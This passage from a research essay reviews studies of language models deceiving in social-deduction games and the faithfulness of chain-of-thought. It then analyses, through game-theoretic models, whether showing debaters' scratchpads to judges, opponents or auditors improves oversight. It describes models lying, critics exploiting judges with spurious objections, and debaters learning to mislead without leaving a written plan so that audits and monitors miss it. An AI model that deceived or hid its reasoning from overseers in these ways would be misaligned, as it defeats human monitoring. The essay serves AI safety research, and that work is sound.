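*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this game. Each game has four Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer who secretly learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect one player. The players bid for the right to speak, and each keeps a scratchpad that the system logs but the other players can't read. In the paper's example, a Werewolf notes privately that Emma is defending it and is probably a Villager, while telling the group that Raj's hesitation is suspicious.

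After every statement, the speaker reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, changed the subject or made something up. The other players separately judge whether the statement was deceptive and give it a suspicion score s between 0 and 1. A player's running suspicion D of another player becomes 0.7s + 0.3D, so the latest statement counts most. Detection counts as accurate when the listeners' judgments match the speaker's report.

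The Werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the Villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. Average suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52 to 62 per cent over the rounds, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor stayed around 45 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models lie readily and detect lies only moderately well. However, the breakdown by role makes it unclear what the self-reports measure.

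| Role | Statements | Speaker called it deceptive | Listeners called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 50% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 60% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 62% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 61% |

Villagers have no secret to protect, yet they labelled 71 per cent of their own statements deceptive. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to hedging and cautious omissions. The question also came with a list of ways to deceive, which may have encouraged that answer. These self-reports barely distinguish players who had to lie from players who didn't, but every detection score uses them as ground truth.

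The detection scores look weaker still next to the base rate. About 72 per cent of the listeners' judgments concerned statements that the speaker had called deceptive, so a listener that flagged every statement would score about 72 per cent on both accuracy and precision (the share of flagged statements that the speaker had called deceptive). The listeners' reported precision was also 72 per cent, and their accuracy was 52 per cent.

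WOLF's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception on 31 per cent of Werewolves' turns, while the table above has 324 statements and a far higher rate. The paper claims that listeners miss omissions and catch fabrications, but in its own breakdown they flagged 57.5 per cent of omissions and 40.1 per cent of fabrications. WOLF is more useful as a design than as a measurement of how often models lie.

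Later work keeps this design but measures different things. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, and the Villagers lose if they exile it. A player who looks guilty may therefore be a Jester seeking votes, while a Werewolf may still look innocent. The prompt for bidding to speak also includes the player's scratchpad, so the private text can affect behaviour. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tracks how an accusation changes observers' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. This is more relevant to debate, because a judge can be misled without ever deciding whether a particular sentence was a lie.

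In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) ran 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o and compared them with 28 games between people, taken from an earlier dataset. GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts, with the roles removed, and guessed the two mafia players. It correctly named at least one of them in 52.3 per cent of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.6 per cent of the human ones. With random guessing, the rates would have been 37.8 and 40.3 per cent.

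Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people do, but a six-point gap is too small to support that. The percentages come from 111 and 87 transcripts, many of them the same game cut off on different days. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about seven points. On the fourth day the order reverses, though few games lasted that long. GPT-4o's messages also averaged 110 words, while the human players' averaged six. And Kao and colleagues count everything a mafia player says as a lie, so they measure how well players blend in, not how often they state falsehoods.

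*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the video game Among Us, where players can also see some of each other's moves. According to the paper, earlier work found that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. WOLF and the Mafia study are compatible with that finding, but neither shows it convincingly.

### Moves and the reasons beside them

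Simpler games make it easier to compare a player's reasons with its choice. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), models play a game in which each side repeatedly chooses to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking a peaceful opponent, second best if both stay peaceful, third best if both attack, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing. Each player also writes private reasoning, which only that player can see in later rounds.

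Four models played 320 games, 80 in each of four versions. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack and the share of private reasoning entries in each of three categories, for the versions where Chupilkin reports them.

| Version | Ends in attack | Fear of being attacked first | Reasoning back from the last round | Trust and signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 27.9% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
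| Three players | 81.3% | 34.4% | 1.8% | – |
| Players know there are ten rounds | 100% | – | 27.3% | – |
| Players can exchange messages | 42.5% | – | – | 14.0% |

So the reasons change along with the moves, in the direction game theory predicts. When players know which round is last, nothing deters an attack in that round. Restraint is therefore pointless in the round before, and so on back to the start. GPT-5 and Gemini spelled out this argument in their logs.

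Players' public messages sometimes matched their private reasoning. One GPT-5 player announced that attacking was the better choice whatever the other player did, and that it was attacking now. Another proposed that each side give one round's notice before attacking. When players could exchange messages, most of the wars that still happened had only one attacker, which suggests that some players kept to a plan the other had abandoned.

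Part of the match between reasons and moves comes from the number of entries each game produces. A peaceful game lasts ten rounds and produces 20 entries from two players, while one that ends in war in the first round produces two. In the basic version, the 28 peaceful games supplied about 84 per cent of the entries, and versions with more war have fewer peaceful entries. This may explain much of the change in talk about cooperation, but it can't explain the jump in reasoning back from the last round.

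Chupilkin asked the models for an action, then a message, then their reasoning. If they filled in the fields in that order, they wrote the explanation after making the choice, so it couldn't have produced that choice, though it could have influenced later rounds. Nearly all the wars in the basic version began in round one, before any player had earlier reasoning to reread. Some of these models also think before they reply, and the log doesn't include that text. Chupilkin warns that the logs are generated text and don't give direct access to a stable psychological state.

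Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open-weight models and found much looser links. They trained probes, simple statistical models that take the network's internal activity as input, to estimate facts such as how often an opponent chooses each move. They also asked the models for the same estimates in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tests. The exception was guessing a secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder kind of probe.

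They then compared each model's play with the best response to its own estimate, meaning the move with the highest expected payoff if the estimate is right. Suppose move A yields 8 if the opponent also plays A and nothing otherwise, while B always yields 3. A player who thinks the opponent will choose A 60 per cent of the time should expect 4.8 from A, so choosing B would be a mistake given that estimate. In repeated two-move games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 per cent of games. Best responses to the estimates the models gave in words would also have done better than their actual play.

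One cause was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best move, the models often chose it with a probability above 90 per cent, but they were much less reliable when B was the best move. They still favoured A when the researchers swapped the labels. A model asked to explain such a move would probably talk about its opponent rather than its preference for the letter.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the estimates affected play by shifting the model's internal activity towards a different estimate. In the two-move games, this brought the model's choices closer to those that fit the new estimate in around 70 per cent of trials, where chance is 50 per cent. Writing the estimate into the prompt had a stronger effect on the moves, though it didn't reliably raise payoffs. The models had to answer with only a letter in these games, which gave them no space to work out a best response.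 For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between estimates and play mostly disappeared with two possible moves but returned with three.

### What makes reasoning faithful

A model's reasoning can be faithful to what produced its output and still be bad reasoning. A player might attack because of a terrible argument and record that argument faithfully. It might also write an excellent argument for a move that it chose only because the move was labelled A.

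Some private reasoning drives a model's choice. In the Mafia study, a mafia player called Finley had to help choose the night's victim. Its reasoning showed that it thought it was voting in the daytime, as the townspeople do, and it voted accordingly. The researchers had used similar wording for both votes, and they changed it. The reasoning looks faithful here, because the vote would make little sense without it. To confirm this, the researchers could have corrected the mistaken sentence, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the vote changed.

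Other reasoning justifies a choice the model has already made. The self-reports in WOLF come after the statements they describe, and the explanations in the attack game may also come after the choices they explain. Such text can still be correct, just as people often explain their past decisions accurately. But changing it wouldn't have changed the decision, and a model can plausibly explain a choice that had some other cause.

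Text can also change to suit an expected reader. In the off-the-record study, participants had the same facts and conversation in front of them for both answers. Only the instructions about the answer and its audience differed, so those instructions must account for the systematic difference in labels. This influence can combine with the others. For example, a debater could use its scratchpad to choose an argument while wording its notes for a researcher it expects to be watching.

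A model can also carry information that it never writes down. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) asked models questions with an unstated middle step. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands requires identifying Spain first. Several scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. When a model repeated the peers' answer, the study looked for the original middle step, "Spain", in the model's internal activity. In the model with the clearest result, Qwen3.5-4B, the original middle step ranked among the top 100 words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated one. The difference was 22 and 24 points in two other models and 3 points in a fourth.

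Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief. The caution matters because the premise doesn't always affect the answer. When they artificially strengthened it, the two Qwen models went back to their original answers. Google's Gemma didn't, although its premise was about as easy to detect as the larger Qwen model's.

These cases suggest a test for the lighthouse scratchpad, where the dishonest debater wrote that the cans refute its answer, then gave a speech that left them out. Researchers could delete the sentence about the cans from the scratchpad and have the model write the speech again. If the new speech mentions the cans, the deleted sentence probably influenced the original speech. If the new speech still omits them, the instruction to pick helpful quotations may be the reason, and the sentence may only describe what the model would have done anyway.

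Even then, the sentence would show that the debater had noticed the evidence, which is a large part of planning a misleading argument. An incriminating scratchpad can therefore be informative even if it isn't fully faithful. An innocent-looking one is much weaker evidence, because a model can act on things it doesn't write down.

### What carries over to debate

A Werewolf has to hide its team, but a debater's side is public. A dishonest debater that knows the truth would privately name the other answer in nearly every debate, and so would an honest debater that believes the wrong one. Counting how often private and public positions differ, as Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues did, would therefore mostly measure how well the debaters know the subject. A more useful count would be how often a debater privately notes a fact that damages its case and then keeps it from the judge.

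A debate judge still doesn't know which side is right, but has better tools for finding out than a Villager does. Villagers often have little to go on besides tone and voting records, while a judge may have verified quotations and always hears from an opponent with a reason to expose a false claim. Weak lie detection in Werewolf raises concern about judges who rely on the debaters' manner, but it doesn't predict how often a judge will be wrong when the evidence can be checked.

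The pressures in debate also differ. In the off-the-record study, the model could avoid trouble by agreeing, and in the attack game both players could gain from reassuring each other. A debater gains nothing by agreeing with its opponent, because it needs to please the judge. For an honest debater that knows the truth, the evidence and the reward favor the same answer, much as they did when the background supported the participant's role and the gap between private and public statements almost vanished, but for a dishonest debater they conflict. If the comparison holds, large gaps should appear mainly on the dishonest side, and their size should depend heavily on the model.

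The confidence bets are the most directly relevant evidence because they come from actual debates, although those debates have no reliable verdicts. The bets give little reason to hope that a losing debater will at least admit it in private. In 35 per cent of the debates where copies of one model faced each other and bet privately, both sides ended up rating their own chances of winning above 75 per cent.

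## Showing the reasoning to the judge

A losing debater may not admit that it is losing, even in private, but its scratchpad can still contain information the judge would want. In the lighthouse debate, any judge who read "The cans sink my answer" would rule against the debater who wrote it. The case for showing the judge the scratchpad depends on the scratchpad recording the debater's plan, the judge being able to understand it, and the debater continuing to write candidly when the judge can read it. The lighthouse debate meets all three conditions because it is an invented example.

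### What the scratchpad records

A scratchpad may well contain a plan, because training usually does nothing directly to remove it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares a model's written reasoning to the activity inside its network, since both may contain things that training penalises in the output, such as an intention to misbehave.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) gives some idea of what a reader could gain from a model's reasoning. The researchers pressed reasoning models to change their answers. A second model then read the reasoning from the moment a model first gave way, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and named the option the reasoning had settled on. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave way 12 per cent of the time with its thinking mode on. In 50.7 per cent of those cases (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to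 62), the reasoning still pointed to the right answer. With thinking off, the model gave way 30.1 per cent of the time, and its text pointed to the right answer in only 12.8 per cent of those cases.

So a judge who read the reasoning could have found the right answer in about half of the cases where the model's stated answer was wrong. In the other half, the judge might have seen nothing suspicious if the scratchpad was unfaithful. These models weren't debating, though, and nobody rewarded them for persuading the reader.

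A debater's scratchpad may also reveal which answer the debater would give if free to choose. A judge who relies on this is taking the debaters' opinion rather than judging the debate, and that opinion is only as good as the debaters' knowledge. When Arnesen and colleagues let a debater choose its own side, the debater was right less often than their judges were after reading the arguments.

### Whether the judge can use it

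*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests whether model judges benefit from reading an answerer's reasoning. One model answered a question, and a judge marked the answer right or wrong, once seeing only the answer and once seeing the reasoning as well. The table covers 500 factual questions answered by the small model Qwen3-8B, which got 23.2 per cent of them right. Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning, then with it.

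| Judge | Verdict correct | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Verdict correct if half the answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 33% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 67% → 55% |
| GPT-4o | 74% → 74% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63% → 76% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% → 84% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 81% → 74% |

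The weak judge accepted nearly everything once it saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake, so it reads well even when it leads to the wrong answer. They conclude that strong judges are more selective and can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors.

The last column makes that conclusion look less secure. It follows from the paper's error rates, though it isn't in the paper, and it assumes those rates stay the same when the mix of answers changes. More than three quarters of the answers here were wrong, so a judge could improve its score by rejecting more answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 11 of the 116 right answers without the reasoning and 51 with it. In a debate, one of the two answers is right, and with that even mix Claude's gain of 8 points becomes a loss of about 7. Only DeepSeek still gains, by about 3 points.

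School mathematics problems were misleading in the opposite direction, making the reasoning look more useful to the judge than it was. Qwen3-8B answered 94 per cent of the problems correctly. When it judged its own answers, reading the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2 to 94.6 per cent, but it accepted 99 per cent of the answers, and accepting all of them unread would have given an accuracy of 94 per cent.

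Better reasoning also misled judges more. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning made every judge more likely to accept wrong ones. Tu and colleagues then altered some of the chains of reasoning. Inserting true but irrelevant facts made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and false statements had a stronger effect. The judges were therefore responding both to whether the reasoning was true and to how smoothly it read. Debaters stronger than their judges will probably write the smoothest reasoning.

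These results may not carry over directly to debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, the interaction has the structure of consultancy, and Tu and colleagues put their judges in much the same position. A debate judge chooses between two answers, so if it trusts any fluent scratchpad, it will trust both, and some of the bias will cancel out. The answerers also had no opponent and no instruction to win, so their reasoning was probably more sincere than a dishonest debater's would be.

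No published debate experiment seems to vary only whether the judge reads the debaters' reasoning. In ten experiments with human judges, Khan and colleagues varied the prompts, the word limits, the strength of the debaters and whether the judge could ask questions, but not who read the scratchpads. Carro and colleagues varied the kind and number of judges. Elasky and colleagues, who shared a critic's reasoning with its opponent, compared debate with consultancy and with a judge who saw only the answer.

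The missing experiment would have to separate the effect of showing the judge the scratchpads from the effect of telling the debaters that they will be read. If the debaters think their scratchpads are private and the judge reads them anyway, any gain in accuracy shows how much candid reasoning helps the judge. If the debaters expect their scratchpads to be read but the judge gets only the speeches, any change in accuracy comes from the debaters thinking or arguing differently. When the questions are about a story the judge can't see, the experiment would also need a comparison group of judges who get extra passages from the story, because the scratchpads may reveal hidden facts.

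### Cheap talk

Whether debaters would stay candid depends partly on their incentives, which economists model in two standard ways. In the cheap talk model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check the message.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will communicate, but only vaguely. Suppose the judge wants to estimate how full the lighthouse's oil tank was, from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. An adviser knows the level and wants the judge's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The adviser can't credibly report the exact level, because if the judge believed the report, the adviser would have a reason to add 0.1. But the adviser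 can credibly say whether the level was above or below 0.3.

The judge's best estimate is 0.15 if it hears "below" and 0.65 if it hears "above". An adviser who knows the level is exactly 0.3 would like the judge to guess 0.4, which is 0.25 from both estimates, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. It prefers "below" at any lower level and "above" at any higher level, so it has no reason to lie. In general, the dividing line falls at ½ − 2b, where b is the size of the bias. Once b reaches 0.25, there is no dividing line, and the adviser can't credibly tell the judge anything about the level. Crawford and Sobel conclude that messages are more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

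A debater's bias is more extreme than the adviser's, because its goal is to have the judge pick its assigned answer whatever the truth is. The prompt that Carro and colleagues gave their debaters forbids them to concede and describes winning as "the primary objective". In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) states that when a sender always wants the same one of two choices, its messages are uninformative in every equilibrium. If one way of writing a scratchpad won more often, debaters on both sides would write that way, and the judge would have no reason to favour it.

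There are exceptions when the receiver has more to decide. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one sells, so it can truthfully say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a debater might truthfully say which of its two arguments is stronger, which could help the judge decide where to look. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, find that a sender with a fixed aim gains credibility by degrading the information that serves that aim. With only two verdicts available, though, neither exception helps the judge choose the winner.

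A second sender can make cheap talk informative. Wolitzky describes a receiver who asks two informed senders the same question and, if their reports differ, takes an action that is bad for both. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium. A debate judge can't do this under the usual rules, since any verdict that hurts one debater helps the other. A protocol could make both debaters lose whenever their scratchpads differ on the facts. But a dishonest debater that expects to lose if it tells the truth does no worse by disagreeing, and could make the honest debater lose too.

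### Verifiable disclosure

In the other standard model, a sender can stay silent but can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) developed this approach by studying sellers who know more than their customers. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) calls these models persuasion games, in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what they do.

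A judge can learn a lot from a debater's silence. Suppose a debater knows how many of Quill's four cans were full and wants the judge to think that as many as possible were full. The debater can show the judge the relevant page or say nothing. Each number from zero to four is equally likely.

If everyone stayed silent, the judge would guess two, so a debater with three or four full cans would do better by showing the page. Silence would then mean zero, one or two, and the judge would guess one, so a debater with two would show the page as well. The judge's guess would then fall to one half, so a debater with one would also show it. Only a debater with none stays silent, and the judge correctly infers zero from silence. In Milgrom's model, buyers likewise assume that whatever a salesman withholds is bad for the product.

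This unravelling happens only if the judge knows that the debater has the information, the debater can show it without giving anything up, and the information can't be faked.

The protocol can guarantee that the debater wrote the scratchpad, which makes it look like verifiable evidence, but this doesn't show that the text describes the debater's plan. If a scratchpad quotes the story, the quotation is evidence, because the judge can have it checked just like a quotation in a speech. The judge can't verify a statement like "I believe the oil had run out", whether it appears in a scratchpad or a speech. When the judge reads the scratchpad before the verdict, and the verdict determines the debater's reward, the scratchpad is in effect another speech.

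*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) covers cases between these two models. The sender can lie, but at a cost of k times a function that grows with the size of the lie. If k is zero, this is cheap talk, and as k grows without limit, senders come close to telling the truth. The cost may come from random audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying a report or an aversion to lying.

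All of these could apply to a debater. Models tend to concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, which works like an aversion to lying. Falsifying a scratchpad can also take effort. A debater that needs the scratchpad to think loses some of its working space when it fills it with text meant only for the judge. This loss probably matters less for a model that can do much of its thinking without writing it down.

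Costs like these don't make senders fully honest. In Kartik's model, nearly every sender exaggerates, and the receiver allows for it. A sender who told the truth would seem worse than it was, because the receiver would discount its message too. An honest lighthouse debater might face the same problem. Its note that "Quill never states a motive" is ordinary preparation, but a judge who expects scratchpads to be flattering could read it as an admission that the case is very weak.

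### When debaters adapt

A model that has only used its scratchpad in private hasn't yet learned to write for a judge, so the first judges to read its scratchpads might benefit a good deal. Suppose half of all claims are false. Signs of planned deception, such as a note to leave out a damaging fact, appear in 60 per cent of the scratchpads for false claims and 5 per cent of those for true ones. The rate for true claims isn't zero because honest debaters also leave things out. The judge rejects a claim if its scratchpad contains any such sign and accepts it otherwise.

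Out of 100 claims, the judge correctly rejects 30 of the 50 false ones and correctly accepts 47.5 of the 50 true ones, so it is right 77.5 per cent of the time. In general, if the sign appears at rate f for false claims and t for true ones, the judge's accuracy is

½ + (f − t)/2.

The result is the same if the judge reads both scratchpads in a debate and the sign appears independently in each. In 57 per cent of debates only the dishonest debater's scratchpad has the sign, and in 2 per cent only the honest debater's does. In the other 41 per cent both scratchpads have it or neither does, so the judge tosses a coin and is right half the time. The judge is therefore right in 57 plus 20.5 per cent of debates, which is again 77.5 per cent.

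Now suppose that debaters learn what the judge is looking for. If the sign then appears in only 30 per cent of scratchpads for false claims, the judge's accuracy drops to 62.5 per cent. If it appears in only 5 per cent, it is as common for false claims as for true ones, and accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than chance. The debaters may still mislead as often as before without writing about it.

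A judge that doesn't notice the debaters have adapted can end up worse off than one that never read the scratchpads. Under the original rates, a judge with no other evidence should think a claim 2.375 times as likely to be true as false (0.95 divided by 0.40) after reading a clean scratchpad, meaning one without the sign. Suppose the speeches have persuaded the judge that a claim is 60 per cent likely to be false. If it then reads a clean scratchpad and applies the old rates, it will put the chance that the claim is true at 61 per cent and change its verdict. It should have kept its first view, because a clean scratchpad is no longer evidence either way once the debaters have adapted.

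OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) describes the effect of training on how much an overseer can learn from written reasoning. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make it less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 study, that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

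A developer could create this reward by accident. If the judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment had seen the scratchpads, its votes would have rewarded any private text that made it more favourable, even without a rule about reasoning. Debaters may also adapt without training, as models did in the off-the-record study when the stated audience changed.

### Reading later, or outside the reward

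One remedy is to let researchers read the scratchpads only after the verdict. This can't help the judge in that debate, but they can learn which plans fooled it, then improve its instructions or choose a stronger judge. If the reading has no consequences for the debater, training doesn't reward it for sanitizing its notes.

Taking a win away from a debater because its scratchpad shows a plan to deceive brings the scratchpad back into the reward. Dropping such debates from the training data has a similar effect. The debater then learns only from the dishonest wins whose plans it didn't write down, so training favours deception that leaves no record.

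A developer could instead use one judge for training and another for real decisions. The training judge would read only the speeches and set the reward, while the second judge would also read the scratchpads. This fits the reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, since training would not directly teach the debater what to write in its scratchpad.

The drawback of this separation is that the training judge can't punish a plan it doesn't see, so training may reward misleading arguments, and the judge making real decisions has to catch more of them. Developers can also undo the separation by hand if they read the scratchpads and keep changing the prompt until the notes look better, because this selects for how the notes look. And a debater told that a judge will read its scratchpad may start writing for that judge, even if the developer kept the scratchpad out of training.

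### Letting the debater choose

A protocol could also let each debater decide whether to open its scratchpad. The unravelling argument suggests that debaters with nothing to hide would open theirs and that the judge would treat a refusal as a bad sign. The argument holds in the 60-and-5-per-cent example if debaters learn that they have this choice only after they have written. Those with clean scratchpads open them, the rest refuse, and the judge is right 77.5 per cent of the time, the same as if disclosure were compulsory.

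But honest debaters may refuse for other reasons, such as to avoid drawing attention to a weak point or to save an argument for the last round. Suppose a third of the debaters with clean scratchpads, on either side, refuse to show them. In total, 73 per cent of those defending false claims and 37 per cent of those defending true ones would then refuse, and the judge's accuracy would fall to 68 per cent.

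The surprise also works only once. Debaters that know about the option before they write can produce reasoning suitable for the judge to see, then disclose it. Everyone then discloses, and the judge learns no more than it would if disclosure were compulsory and the debaters had adapted to the rule.

Voluntary disclosure works better for the story than for the scratchpad, because the judge knows that the debaters have the story and the quote checker can confirm what it contains. A judge could ask each debater for every passage that mentions oil. If the dishonest debater supplies the inspector scene and leaves out the cans, a text search can show that the list is incomplete. The judge then learns about the cans without trusting anyone's account of a plan. A search won't find every relevant passage, though, since evidence about Quill's motive might not contain any obvious word to search for.

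### Auditing a sample

Sampled audits try to make misleading arguments unprofitable without the cost of reading every scratchpad. Suppose a dishonest debater wins 30 per cent of its debates if it argues fairly and 45 per cent if it misleads. An auditor reads the scratchpads in a random share r of debates after the verdict, and detects misleading arguments with probability d. A debater that the auditor catches forfeits the win. Misleading then wins with probability 0.45(1 − rd), which has to be below 0.30 for the audits to deter it. This requires

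rd > 1/3.

If the auditor detects 60 per cent of cases, it must audit more than about 56 per cent of debates. If it detects 20 per cent, no rate is high enough, because a debater who misleads still wins 36 per cent of the time when the auditor reads every scratchpad. Auditing one debate in twenty would make little difference even with perfect detection, since a debater who misleads would still win almost 43 per cent of the time.

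A larger penalty reduces the auditing needed. The table compares forfeiting the debate with forfeiting it and also losing the value of one more win.

| Share of misleading arguments the auditor detects | Audits needed, forfeit only | Audits needed, forfeit plus one win |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | More than 56% | More than 17% |
| 40% | More than 83% | More than 26% |
| 20% | No rate is enough | More than 52% |
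| 10% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

If the auditor detects 60 per cent of misleading arguments in the debates it audits, auditing one debate in twenty would deter them only if the penalty on top of forfeiting were worth more than about four and a half wins. With a penalty that large, an honest debater wrongly accused would lose more than it could win back in several debates, and might learn to leave anything that looks like strategy out of its notes. False accusations also weaken deterrence by making fair argument slightly less rewarding. If the auditor wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the debaters who argued fairly, the share of debates it must audit when forfeiting is the only penalty rises from 56 to 59 per cent, at the same detection rate.

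The calculation treats the detection rate as fixed, but the audits may lower it. They are one of the lying costs in Kartik's model, and a debater can avoid them either by not misleading or by not writing down that it is misleading. Suppose that without a written plan, its misleading arguments win only 40 per cent of debates instead of 45. That is still more than the 30 per cent it wins without misleading, so its best strategy is to mislead without writing down the plan. Detection could then fall from 60 per cent to 20, and a forfeit would no longer be enough to deter it.

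An auditor can avoid this by checking the speeches against the story as well as reading the scratchpads. With the full text, the auditor can find the four cans the dishonest debater left out and see that nothing in the story supports the claim about paraffin. This takes far longer than skimming a scratchpad for suspicious notes, so there is good reason to do it only for a sample. The check will sometimes flag a debater that misread the story, so the scratchpad is still useful for telling mistakes from deliberate deception.

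## Showing the reasoning to the opponent

An auditor who checks speeches against the full story has to read a lot. The opponent has already read the story, and it gains whenever it exposes a false claim. If it could see the other side's scratchpad, it might catch deception that a judge would miss, without adding much to the judge's reading.

### What an opponent can do with a scratchpad

A scratchpad can be thousands of words long, most of them harmless. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving imagines two debaters who each write a 300-page book and then debate which is better. If one book has a malicious argument in the middle, the other debater only has to point to that passage. Similarly, the honest lighthouse debater could pick "The cans sink my answer" out of a long scratchpad and quote it to the judge.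 It could also say nothing about the scratchpad and use it to prepare a reply to the paraffin story.

Showing the reasoning to the opponent works best if the opponent is better than the judge at spotting errors. In 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, models that could solve 60 to 74 per cent of the problems were right 76 to 91 per cent of the time when they checked a solution. But the model that acted as critic was better than the judge at checking solutions in only three of the five pairings. In the other two they were about equal, and such an opponent would probably get no more from a scratchpad than the judge would.

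Rewarding the opponent for winning also helps less than it seems to, because the opponent will use whatever persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Models often write down doubts and false starts on the way to a correct answer. A critic like this could quote them from the scratchpad, and a real "wait, this can't be right" may mislead the judge more than an invented quotation would.

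### What the honest side loses

In the lighthouse debate, the honest debater notes in its scratchpad that Quill never states a motive. A dishonest debater that reads this can open with the missing motive, before the honest debater has explained the letter about smugglers. It also learns that the honest debater expects it to quote Quill's lie to the inspector, so it can look for a different quotation. As in the two-story example, preparation can lose its value once the other side has seen it.

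An opponent who sees a debater's private reasoning may also respond to that instead of the speech. Suppose the honest debater considers saying that Quill knew the smugglers by name, finds no support for this in the story and drops the idea. The dishonest debater could spend its next speech refuting it. The judge might then think the honest debater had made the claim, and the honest debater would have to use some of its 150 words to deny it.

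A protocol could forbid debaters to quote each other's scratchpads. The honest debater could still use what it read there to find a supporting quotation in the story. That would be enough to establish that the cans were full, but not to show the judge that the opponent had left them out of its argument on purpose.

Finally, a debater on either side can write decoy reasoning in its scratchpad to mislead its rival, as in the two-story example, but this leaves less room for its actual reasoning.

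### One-sided, mutual and delayed disclosure

A protocol can't single out the dishonest debater's scratchpad, but it can open the scratchpad of a particular role. In a debate between a solver and a critic, everyone knows who has which role, and the designer may be more worried about one of them. For example, when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic bluffed, so the solver would have had the most to gain from reading its opponent's reasoning.

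| Who reads what | What it could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The critic reads the solver's scratchpad | A step that the solver doubted but presented as certain | A correct solver's passing doubts become ammunition |
| The solver reads the critic's scratchpad | An objection that the critic made up | The solver can prepare an excuse before it hears a valid objection |
| Each reads the other's before the speeches | Plans on both sides, in time to prepare evidence | Neither side can prepare in private, and both have a reason to write decoys |
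| Each reads the other's after the speeches, then writes one short reply | Plans that the debaters have already carried out | The judge has more to read, and neither side has much room for new evidence |

The last rule looks most promising for assigned-side debates, because the honest debater has already used its preparation by the time anyone sees it. Opening each round's scratchpads before the next round protects less, because it would reveal the dishonest debater's note about paraffin in time to be useful, but also the honest debater's plans for later rounds. Delay also doesn't make a debater candid if it knows from the start that its rival will eventually read the text. These are predictions, since the debate experiments described so far didn't compare the rules.

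Telling debaters more about the judge makes them stronger players but may also show them how to manipulate the judge. In the Future of Life Institute interview, however, Irving says that perhaps nobody should use a method that can be made safe only by hiding information from very strong agents. The same worry applies to a debate that the honest side can win only while its notes stay private, since a strong opponent may guess what is in them.

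### Cross-examination

An opponent can also test a debater's story without seeing its scratchpad. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work at OpenAI in late 2019, proposes cross-examination. They developed the method after running debates between people about physics puzzles, in which the dishonest debaters often dodged questions or used phrases whose meaning they could change later.

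One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent questioned the increase in displacement, the debater took "the iceberg" to mean only the ice. If the opponent questioned the spill, the debater took it to mean the ice and the air together. In general, the dishonest debater makes a vague claim X and says that X implies Y. On one reading X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on another it implies Y but is false. The debater waits to see which part its opponent attacks, then chooses the reading that makes that part true.

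Cross-examination takes away that choice:

1. The questioner picks an earlier statement by its opponent and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The system makes a copy of the opponent as it was just after that statement. The copy has no record of anything that happened later.
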